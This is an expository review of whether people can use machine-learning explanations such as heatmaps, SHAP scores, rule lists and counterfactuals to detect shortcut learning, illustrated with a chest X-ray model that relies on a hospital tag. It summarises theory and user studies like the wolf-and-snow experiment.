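# How well people can use model explanations to detect spurious correlations

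## Spurious correlations, explanations and the task given to the human

A machine-learning model learns to predict a label, such as a diagnosis, from labelled examples. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, so it can come to depend on any property of the input that improves the match, including ones unrelated to the task. A model that depends on such a property can score very well in one setting and fail in another. Researchers have built many tools to explain what a model's predictions depend on, and a common argument for these tools is that a person who reads the explanation can catch the fault before the model is used. Experiments can test this argument, but the terms need to be defined carefully because "the explanation revealed the problem" can mean several different things.

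### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Suppose developers train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. About a third of the X-rays from the first hospital show pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the second. Technicians at the first hospital put a small metal tag on each patient, and it appears in the corner of the image. In the pooled data, the tag therefore predicts pneumonia.

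This simplifies a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Metal tokens marking the patient's left or right side often appeared in a site-specific way. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

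The link between the tag and the diagnosis is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model learns it and uses it to predict. A cloudy patch in the lung, by contrast, is a genuine feature, since its link to the label reflects what pneumonia does to a lung and should still hold at another hospital.

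Spurious correlations have different sources. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the background of a photograph predicts the type of bird in any representative sample, however large. The tag's link to pneumonia came from how the dataset was assembled, and it disappears if both hospitals contribute the same proportion of sick patients.

Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature changes the model's prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure it with a "spurious score". They take images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to the tag's class *j*, paste the tag in, and count how often the prediction flips to *j*:

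score = P( prediction with tag = *j* | prediction without tag ≠ *j* )

A model with a score above 0.85 counts as spurious in their experiments, and one below 0.1 as normal.

Reliance on the tag does its damage when the data change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, or P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y), where X is the image and Y the diagnosis. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives dissimilar groups of patients and inconsistent ways of acquiring images as examples of what produces one. The differences can be very large. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. For the pneumonia model, Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two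 training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

### Why test accuracy does not expose the shortcut

Developers normally test a model on images they set aside at random before training. Those images come from the same two hospitals, so the tag predicts pneumonia in them about as well as it did in training, and a model that uses the tag passes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same thing in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on test images built the same way. Only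 images that break the pattern can reveal which rule a model uses. The network's accuracy on such images fell to chance because it had learned position.

A shortcut can raise the test score. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set of Zech and colleagues. The team then assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in the gap between pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who looked only at the usual test would have preferred the model that did worse in Indiana.

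A model can also learn a shortcut that doesn't improve its test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that training runs identical except for their random seed can produce models with equally good test results but different shortcuts. More recent models have shortcuts too. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined a medical model pre-trained on both images and reports. Classifiers attached to its image network reached an AUC of 0.839 for collapsed lung, but the confidence patterns across the network's layers resembled those of a model that uses chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition.

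Testing a model at another hospital helps if the shortcut fails there, but it may still work. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, conclude that external data are insufficient to ensure that a model uses medically relevant pathology. Someone still has to find out which features the model uses and decide whether it should use them.

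### Two meanings of "cause"

The tag causes the model's diagnosis if adding the tag and leaving everything else alone would change the output. A test on the model can settle whether it does. In this kind of test, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, the tester changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes in a way it should not.

Whether the tag has anything to do with pneumonia is a question about the world. Tests on the model can't answer it, because the model would respond to the tag in the same way whether or not the tag meant anything. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) similarly warns that when a method switches a feature on and off, an effect on the prediction does not, in general, indicate causality in real life. The answer has to come from someone who knows how hospitals take X-rays.

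| | Genuine feature of the task | Not a genuine feature |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the model's output | Cloudy patch in the lung: sound evidence, and the model uses it | Hospital tag: a shortcut |
| Changing it leaves the output as it was | Cloudy patch that the model ignores: missed evidence | Hospital tag that the model ignores: a spurious correlation in the data, but no shortcut |

An inspector looking for shortcuts wants the top right cell and needs the answers to both questions to find it. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each feature contributed to a prediction. About 42.5% of the papers treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome, for example about which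 customers are likely to leave. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that explaining the model and explaining the data can both be legitimate aims, depending on the application. An explanation used to catch a shortcut has to be true to the model, because the tag is correlated with pneumonia in the data whether or not the model uses it.

It is tempting to answer the question about the world with a causal analysis of the data. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate for each feature how the real outcome Y would change if someone set the feature by hand, which the notation "do" expresses:

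Δ = E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]

Their small worked examples include features that help a model predict the outcome without affecting it, and a feature that affects the outcome only through another feature and so gets little credit in the model. This is useful, but a feature can be genuine without causing the outcome. For example, pneumonia causes the cloudy patch in the image. Removing the patch would not cure the patient, so its Δ is zero, but a radiologist would want the model to use it.

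Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the strict causal test either. Statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious, but only 12 of the 287 papers examined in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) relied on that definition. More common tests were whether the correlation generalises to new data (44% of papers), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it does harm (28%) and whether a human would use it (18%). Many papers combined these tests.

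### What the person gets to see

A per-instance, or local, explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat nearly every technique as offering both, with local and global versions of feature scores, counterfactuals, simplified models and rankings of training examples. These formats still differ a good deal in what they show the reader.

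A heatmap is a per-instance explanation that colours the parts of one image that mattered most to one prediction. For the X-ray model, an accurate heatmap would highlight the corner with the tag. Zech and colleagues published heatmaps of this sort with the metal token brightly marked, but they came from a separate network that predicted the hospital. They show that the token identifies the site, but not how much the pneumonia model used it. Bell and Wang incorrectly describe them as revealing what the pneumonia model had learned.

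Example-based explanations show an X-ray alongside the training images that most resemble it or that most influenced the model's prediction for it. If all of these images carry a tag, the reader may notice the pattern. This format explains a single prediction with evidence drawn from the whole training set.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, here the same X-ray without the tag, together with the new prediction. If the prediction changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy", the tag mattered for this patient. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that synthetically modifies chest X-rays to identify shortcuts. A single counterfactual is a per-instance explanation, but repeating the edit over a large set of images and counting how often the prediction flips gives a global measure. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is such a count.

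Concept explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms of recognisable patterns, usually shown through example images. In the TCAV method, the user supplies a concept, for example as a set of images with tags, and gets a score for how strongly the model's predictions of "pneumonia" depend on it. This score is global because it covers a whole class. Tools that also mark the concepts present in a single image combine global and local explanations.

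Global weights give each feature one number for the entire model. A large positive weight beside "metal tag" would be hard to overlook, but someone first has to turn each X-ray into a list of named findings, because pixels have no names. A rule list is also global and would contain a line such as "if there is a metal tag in the corner, the model predicts pneumonia", ideally with the share of images the rule covers and how often it holds. When the model is too complex to read directly, both formats can come from a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate it. LIME also uses a surrogate but fits it only to the neighbourhood of one input, so its explanations are per-instance.

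Finally, a written rationale explains one prediction in ordinary sentences, and language models now produce these on request. For the X-ray, it might mention the tag. It might also give a textbook account of a cloudy lower lobe even though the model based its prediction on the tag.

All of these formats depend on faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, which can't safely be assumed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of scoring methods, a positive score need not mean that increasing the feature increases the output. Readers add errors when they treat a per-instance explanation as global. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, which might lead a reader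 to conclude that words at least as positive as "memorable" score at least that high. That rule covered 1.6% of the words in the collection and held for only 3.1% of those. For it to hold 90% of the time, the range of scores had to be widened to between −0.01 and 1, which means little more than "not negative". The EXSUM method, which builds rules about the model from many per-instance scores and then checks them, is another mixture.

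### Four steps from explanation to action

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. The model relies on a hospital tag, but she doesn't know this. Four things have to happen for the explanations to help her.

The person checking the model has to see examples that contain the spurious feature, such as a tag on an X-ray. If she looks at heatmaps for twenty X-rays and none of them has a tag, no heatmap can highlight one, however faithful it is. She also has to notice the pattern, which is harder when the tag is one bright spot among several. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They saw why only when they went through the images by hand and found that those from the emergency scanners had inverted colours and distinctive text.

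Then she has to judge that the pattern is spurious, which can depend heavily on what the model is for. In many hospitals, chest drains are correlated with collapsed lungs, so a model that detects drains may well generalise. But in an emergency department, as Zech and colleagues point out, it could miss patients who have no drain because they haven't yet been treated. An inspector would reject this model if she asked whether it helps with diagnosis, but would accept it if she asked only whether the correlation holds elsewhere.

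Finally, she has to act, by refusing to deploy the model, asking for a new one, or overruling it on particular patients. She could see the tag, understand that it is irrelevant, and still approve the model because its accuracy is high.

How much of this work the person must do depends on the set-up. A rule list that contains the tag rule states the pattern in words. Telling the engineer about the tag beforehand also reduces her work, because she can then pick out tagged images and check them. Her task therefore differs between a known shortcut, which she has been told of or suspects, and an unknown one, which she must discover.

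Studies also differ in which of the four steps they measure. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and to give their reasons. Other studies gave participants narrower tasks.

| What participants do | Steps tested | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate whether the model is fit to deploy | All four together | Which step failed, if the rating is wrong |
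| Predict the model's output on new inputs | Meeting the evidence, noticing the pattern | Whether they see anything wrong with the pattern |
| Name the features the model uses | Meeting the evidence, noticing the pattern | Whether they would object to those features |
| Label rules as sensible or spurious | Judging | Whether they would have found the rule themselves |
| Make the final decision with the model's help | Acting, one case at a time | How much of the accuracy is their own skill at the task |

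These measures can give different results. A participant who has learned that the model labels tagged X-rays "pneumonia" will predict its output very well but may still think the model is excellent. A low deployment rating does not necessarily show that a participant noticed the fault, since a person who distrusts every model will also reject the faulty one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore collected ratings of normal models as well. An explanation format counts as helpful only if it lowers the faulty model's rating without also lowering the normal model's.

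## What theory says an explanation can reveal

An explanation can fail to expose a shortcut even if the reader makes no mistakes. Some of these failures follow from simple arithmetic and others from mathematical proofs. All of them limit what any experiment with human participants could find.

### How many explanations a person would have to read

Suppose the hospital tag appears in a share p of the X-rays, and the engineer reads explanations for k X-rays picked at random. Each X-ray has a probability of 1 − p of having no tag, so the chance that at least one of them has a tag is

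1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the tag appears in 1% of the images, she has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 explanations. She would need 299 explanations for a 95% chance.

| Share of inputs with the tag | Chance that 20 explanations include one | Explanations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if every explanation of a tagged image highlights the tag and seeing it once is enough to make her suspect a pattern. If she has to see it twice and 1% of the images are tagged, 20 explanations give her a 1.7% chance of suspecting a pattern, and she needs 473 for a 95% chance. Few people would read that many. When Zhou and colleagues simulated how people generalise from single explanations, they used 10 to represent a careful inspection and called 30 "quite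 cumbersome".

The engineer can do much better by choosing which inputs to look at. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia for 10% of all X-rays, including every tagged one. Tagged images then make up 10% of the pneumonia predictions, and 20 explanations drawn only from those predictions have an 88% chance of including a tagged image. Starting with the model's mistakes, though natural, can lower her chances. If the tag nearly always goes with pneumonia in the test data, the model will make few mistakes on tagged images, so they will be rarer among the mistakes than in a random sample. For a known shortcut, she can look only at tagged images, which raises p to 1.

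Software can also choose which inputs a person examines. A method called submodular pick computes explanations for a large pool of inputs and selects a few that together cover as many of the important features as possible, so the computer does most of the searching. Global explanations automate more of the search. A program that looks for patterns across 100,000 X-rays, including about 1,000 tagged ones, can give the engineer one line about the tagged group.

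This works only if the program can describe the tag and doesn't discard rare patterns to keep its output short. A rule list limited to patterns found in at least 2% of images would leave the tag out. And if the data contain no tagged images, neither a program nor a person can find the tag by searching them.

### What a feature score implies about the model

The sampling calculation assumes that the explanation of each image is correct. The most popular scoring methods have no general guarantee of this.

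SHAP scores a feature by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. To leave a feature out, SHAP fills in values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. It repeats the comparison for different combinations of the remaining features and takes a weighted average. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a comparison image, often all black, to the actual image and adds up how much each pixel changes the output along the way. Both methods therefore measure against a baseline, which is the other patients for SHAP and the comparison image for Integrated Gradients.

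In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study scoring methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction on the baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here f is the model, x is the input, Φⱼ is the score of feature j, and X is a random draw from the baseline. A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own contribution whenever the model is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature.

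They then imagine a reader who sees the scores for one input and must decide between two possibilities. Either the model ignores small changes to a certain feature, or it responds to them by at least some amount ε. The reader may use any rule for turning scores into an answer. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of catching a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing one that ignores it. A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 50% on both, which already meets this limit. However cleverly someone interprets the scores, the guarantee is no better than for guessing.

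A model with a single input shows why. Let the input be the brightness of the tag, from 0 (no tag) to 4, with each level equally common in the baseline. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score, which has to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Here are four models and their scores for an X-ray with brightness 2:

| Model | Predictions at brightness 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score at brightness 2 | Effect of a one-step change |
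|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | None |
| B | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | Large |
| C | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 | None |
| D | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.2 | Large |

A score of either 0 or 0.2 could come from a model that ignores brightness or from one that reacts strongly to it. This is because the score depends partly on the predictions at brightness 0 and 4, which can vary without affecting how the model behaves near 2. The proof uses the same idea for models with any number of features.

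The theorem has conditions, and some of them matter for shortcuts. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about. A tag that is either present or absent has no such values. If the model adds up separate contributions, completeness and linearity then give a tagged image the score

Φ(tag) = (1 − q) × (f(tag) − f(no tag))

where f is now the tag's own contribution and q is the share of baseline images with a tag. Unless every baseline image has one, this score is zero only when the model ignores the tag, so here the score does its job.

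The result also requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, which is usually true of neural networks but not of linear models. It does not apply to methods that lack either of the two properties. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, reliably shows whether the model responds to sufficiently small changes.

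The theorem covers guarantees that hold for every model in a class, and the networks people actually train might be easier to interpret. To test this, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image tests concerned the effect of changing a single pixel. A tag covers many pixels, and a person would react to the whole bright patch, so these results are less relevant to heatmaps of tags than the theorem, which the team extends to groups of features.

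Testing the model directly avoids the problem. If there is a limit L on how fast the output can change, someone can try n random values of the feature within a distance δ and check whether the output ever moves by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it catches a model that does respond with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula has the same form as the sampling calculation, but a computer does the repetitions. In the team's example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check ten watermark pixels with over 90% sensitivity.

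Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, conclude more broadly that several popular explanation formats for tabular data are uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complex. They start from all the models the reader considers possible. Seeing a prediction rules some of these out, and the explanation may rule out more. By their weak standard, an explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on some random sample of other inputs.

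| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | The gradient is bounded and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP scores | Decision trees of any depth | The reader knows a limit on the depth |
| Rule that holds for most inputs it covers | Decision trees of any depth | The reader knows a limit on the depth |
| Rule that holds for all inputs it covers | None of the classes studied | Always, even for trees of any depth |
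| Counterfactual found by a rough search | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | The reader knows a limit on the depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Always, since no closer input gets a different label |

For the formats that fail, the same holds for any finite number of explanations (for rules, provided they do not overlap). This is consistent with the sampling calculation, in which 299 explanations were nearly sure to include the tag, because that calculation assumes each explanation is right about what the model relies on. Günther and colleagues ask what a reader could conclude with certainty without that assumption. They leave open whether many explanations could rule models out with high probability, and they accept that explanations can be useful for debugging. An inspector looking for shortcuts doesn't need certainty from a heatmap, because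 a suspicion is enough to justify a direct test.

A person using explanations has a harder problem if they come from a company that may have made them up. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who pool many predictions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. The auditors may need an impractically large number of queries, particularly when the inputs have many features.

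### What a summary of the model leaves out

A rule list or surrogate describes the whole model, so users don't have to come across an image that reveals the spurious correlation. But it has to be short enough to read, so it leaves things out. Suppose a surrogate for the pneumonia model uses only the lungs. The model predicts pneumonia for every tagged image, the surrogate predicts "healthy" for those images, and the two agree on everything else. If 1% of images have tags, the surrogate matches the model 99% of the time, and most people would call it faithful. At a hospital where 30% of images have tags, it matches only 70% of the time.

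Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version. Take an explanation that makes predictions of its own, as a surrogate does, and suppose that on the original data its average error is within ε₀ of the error of the model it stands for. Suppose also that there is a region A of inputs where its error is higher than the model's by at least δ on average. Now shift the data, so that a share λ of the inputs comes from A and the rest from the original mix. On the shifted data, the explanation's error exceeds the model's by at least

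λδ − ε₀

In the example, ε₀ is 0.01, δ is 1 and λ is about 0.29, so the gap must be at least 0.28, and it is actually 0.30. Li measures error against the true outcomes. The example measures it against the model's own predictions, because faithfulness here means agreement with those predictions. The algebra is the same.

The proof is short because the error on the shifted data is a weighted average of the error on the original data and the error in A. The proof assumes that A exists. Li argues separately that anything simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, but the theorem doesn't show how to find those inputs or estimate how common they are. Li also concludes that a small shift is enough to make any single explanation go wrong. This conclusion is too strong, because a small λ guarantees only a small gap, and a λ below ε₀/δ guarantees none.

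The theorem is less of a problem for a single rule that someone has checked on the model. A surrogate makes a prediction for every input, whereas the rule "if there is a tag, the model predicts pneumonia" applies only to tagged images. If a new hospital differs only in having more tagged images, the rule still holds for the same share of them, although the same shift made the surrogate unreliable.

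The rule can still fail if the new hospital has a different mix of tagged images. If the rule holds for 98% of tagged images and the exceptions are all images of children, it would be useless at a children's hospital. A rule with no exceptions has no region A, so it holds however the inputs change, as long as the model stays the same. This fits Günther and colleagues' finding that only perfect rules remain informative for trees of any depth.

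It is hard to show that a rule has no exceptions. The Anchors method searches for a rule that is sufficient for one prediction, so that changing the other features should not matter. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines a rule's precision as the expected share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction. The method estimates this share by sampling from a chosen distribution, so its accuracy depends on that choice. If 299 random tagged images contain no exception, an exception rate of 1% or more is implausible at the 95% confidence level, but a lower rate remains plausible.

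Formal methods can check explanations by proof instead of sampling. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes such checks on Anchors rules for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. It cites a significant likelihood that explanations of this kind are consistent with the wrong prediction. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) presents algorithms that compute short rules with guaranteed precision for single decision trees. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse in this way.

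Even a rule without exceptions may name the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of two perfectly correlated features. The model uses only the second and the explanation mentions only the first, yet the explanation matches the model on every input. Similarly, if tags and distinctive text always appear together on X-rays, a rule about tags will perfectly match a model that uses only the text. The explanation fails when the features start to vary independently. If each feature is then positive half the time, the explanation matches the model on only about half of the inputs.

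An inspector has to break the correlation to find out which feature matters, for example by pasting the tag into images without the text. Lakkaraju and colleagues build a similar test into the explanation by training a surrogate to match the model under the worst of a set of small changes to the inputs. If the surrogate's average worst-case error is at most ε, changing one feature within that set shifts the outputs of the surrogate and the model by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the set. On data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, these surrogates were more robust to distribution shift than LIME and SHAP.

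Correlated features can also make global scores misleading. Many researchers average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) presents a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero on every input in the data. This can happen because SHAP fills in values from other inputs, which means running the model on combinations that never occur. The model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel out its behaviour on real ones.

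Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores fixes this, because it breaks the correlations between features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, across the range of inputs this shuffling creates, a feature's score is zero everywhere if and only if the model does not depend on that feature. They also prove that a small average score means the feature has little effect, even for the approximate version of SHAP that most people use. An inspector with tabular data who shuffles first can therefore use global scores to establish that a feature has little or no effect on the model.

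### Why judging a feature takes outside knowledge

A perfectly faithful explanation, like a test on the model, cannot show whether a feature is genuine. The engineer might learn that the model relies on a thin bright line across the X-ray, but the line might come from a faulty scanner or from fluid between the lobes of the lung. Every heatmap, rule and score could be the same in both cases.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) develop a framework that leads to the same conclusion. They distinguish three things a person might understand. The task decision boundary f gives the right answer for each input, the model decision boundary g gives the model's answer, and the model error z marks the inputs where the two differ. They reviewed 32 papers that tested people's understanding and found that every quantitative measure of behaviour concerned one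 of these three.

Standard methods compute an explanation from g alone. Such an explanation can help people guess the model's prediction when they can't see it. Once they see the prediction, the explanation cannot further improve their understanding of f or z unless they have some knowledge of the task. The proof relies on the explanation being independent of the right answer, given the input and the model.

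Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with sports, but can't tell whether the connection makes sense. A person who knows the language can ask whether the model uses relevant information and whether it uses that information sensibly. The researchers call these intuitions about relevance and about mechanism. A model that relied on a metal tag would fail on relevance, and one that treated clear lungs as a sign of pneumonia would fail on mechanism.

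Explanations may still be useful for debugging, because the theorem applies to a person without knowledge of the task. Chen and colleagues point out that developers often know the right answers and learn from one case to the next. An inspector may need even less knowledge, since someone who can't diagnose pneumonia could still know that metal tags don't cause it.

People's intuitions about which features are spurious can also be wrong. In research on detecting fake hotel reviews, a model gave weight to the word "Chicago", which looks like an obvious shortcut. One reason it worked was an accident of the dataset, since crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels. But people who invent a review also tend to mention fewer specific places, and that difference might well hold elsewhere. Judging the feature would require knowing both how the researchers collected the data and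 how people lie.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the task to the explanation, for instance that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. This would help a reader find rules that already fail. If the accuracy figure comes from the usual test data, it could mislead a reader looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut is accurate on that data. The reader would learn more from a figure measured at another hospital, but that figure would be evidence about the world as well as the model.

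The researchers also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a made-up model prediction and a made-up claim about which feature had mattered most. When the features had their real names, participants agreed with the model 54.32% of the time. When the features were called "feature A" and "feature B", agreement rose to 70.64%, so people who couldn't judge the reasons tended to go along with the model.

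Another comparison, among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, is more relevant to shortcuts. When the model made the prediction they would expect and cited education, they agreed 90.71% of the time. When it made the same prediction but cited age, which pointed the other way, they still agreed 83.57% of the time, only about seven percentage points less. While a shortcut works, it also produces expected answers for bad reasons. However, these participants were judging single predictions and had not been asked to inspect the model.

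### What experiments should find

If these arguments are right, the value of a global explanation should depend on how common the shortcut is in the inputs that participants see. When half the images have a tag, a handful of heatmaps will include several, and a rule list has little advantage. When only 1% of images have a tag, most people who read 20 random heatmaps should miss the shortcut, while those who read a rule that names it should have a good chance of noticing it. Telling participants about the shortcut beforehand should remove much of this advantage if they can choose which images to examine.

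In theory, participants who rely on feature scores will reject some sound models and approve some faulty ones. They should do better if they can edit an input and see the new prediction. A global summary of the model should fail to reveal the shortcut when it leaves the shortcut out, even if it matches the model's predictions on 99% of the test data.

If the argument about outside knowledge is right, people can get better at guessing a model's output without getting better at spotting its faults. Experts should have their largest advantage over non-experts when the spurious feature looks plausible, as a chest drain does, and only a small one when it is a metal tag. If the features have no names, explanations should still help people predict the model's output but should no longer help them tell a shortcut from a genuine feature. If an experiment showed that explanations did help people tell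 the two apart, with no other clue to what the features were, it would count against the framework of Chen and colleagues.

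## Experiments in which people must reject a faulty model

Researchers can test whether explanations help people detect a faulty model by building one with a known shortcut, showing people explanations of it and asking whether they would use it. They have run such experiments since 2016, mostly with heatmaps and other explanations of individual predictions. The first results were encouraging, but the benefit looked much smaller in later studies, which added comparison groups, warned only some of the participants and gave clinicians biased models.

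### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

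The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

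| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may come from looking at the photographs again or hearing the same question again. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and 12 students had already suspected the background from the predictions alone. The students didn't rate a sound classifier, so the fall in trust could partly reflect a general suspicion of anything LIME explained. The rise in mentions of snow is harder to dismiss, because the students had to name the right feature.

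The set-up also made the shortcut easy to find. If the ten photographs were evenly split between the two animals, five of them showed snow, which gave students enough examples to notice it. They also needed no special knowledge to recognise that snow is not part of a wolf. In simulations for the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that users recognise an untrustworthy feature whenever an explanation shows one, so the simulations did not test that judgement.

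For some years, researchers cited the wolf study as evidence that explanations expose shortcuts. (In later experiments with the same two animals, people had to predict a model's output instead.) By 2022, Adebayo and colleagues could contrast the wolf study with several others in which practitioners had struggled to use explanations to find a model's faults. They suggested that explanations had mostly worked for shortcuts that people already knew or suspected. The wolf study doesn't fit this account perfectly, since nobody had told the students about the snow. But the snow was easy to see, and half the students had thought of it unaided.

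### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

To test their account, Adebayo and colleagues trained models with known shortcuts. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty. They then measured each model's spurious score, which is how often adding a mark flips the prediction. The faulty models scored above 0.85 on the marks they were trained with and the normal models scored below 0.1 on every mark, which confirmed that only the faulty models relied on the marks.

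Because the team knew where each mark was, they also knew what an ideal heatmap of a faulty model would look like, with the mark lit up and everything else dark. They compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. By their rule of thumb, a value of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. If S is this similarity and E(model, image) is a heatmap, the three measures are

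known-signal detection = S( E(faulty, marked), ideal heatmap )

cause for concern = S( E(faulty, unmarked), E(normal, unmarked) )

false alarm = S( E(normal, marked), E(faulty, marked) )

A high value is good only for the first measure. A high cause-for-concern value means that the faulty model's heatmaps of untagged images look like a normal model's, so a person who sees only those images has no sign of the fault. A high false-alarm value means that a normal model's heatmap of a tagged image looks like a faulty model's, so the person may reject the normal model.

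The table gives the hand X-ray results for four heatmap methods, all of which start from the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backprop keeps only the positive signals as it works back through the network.

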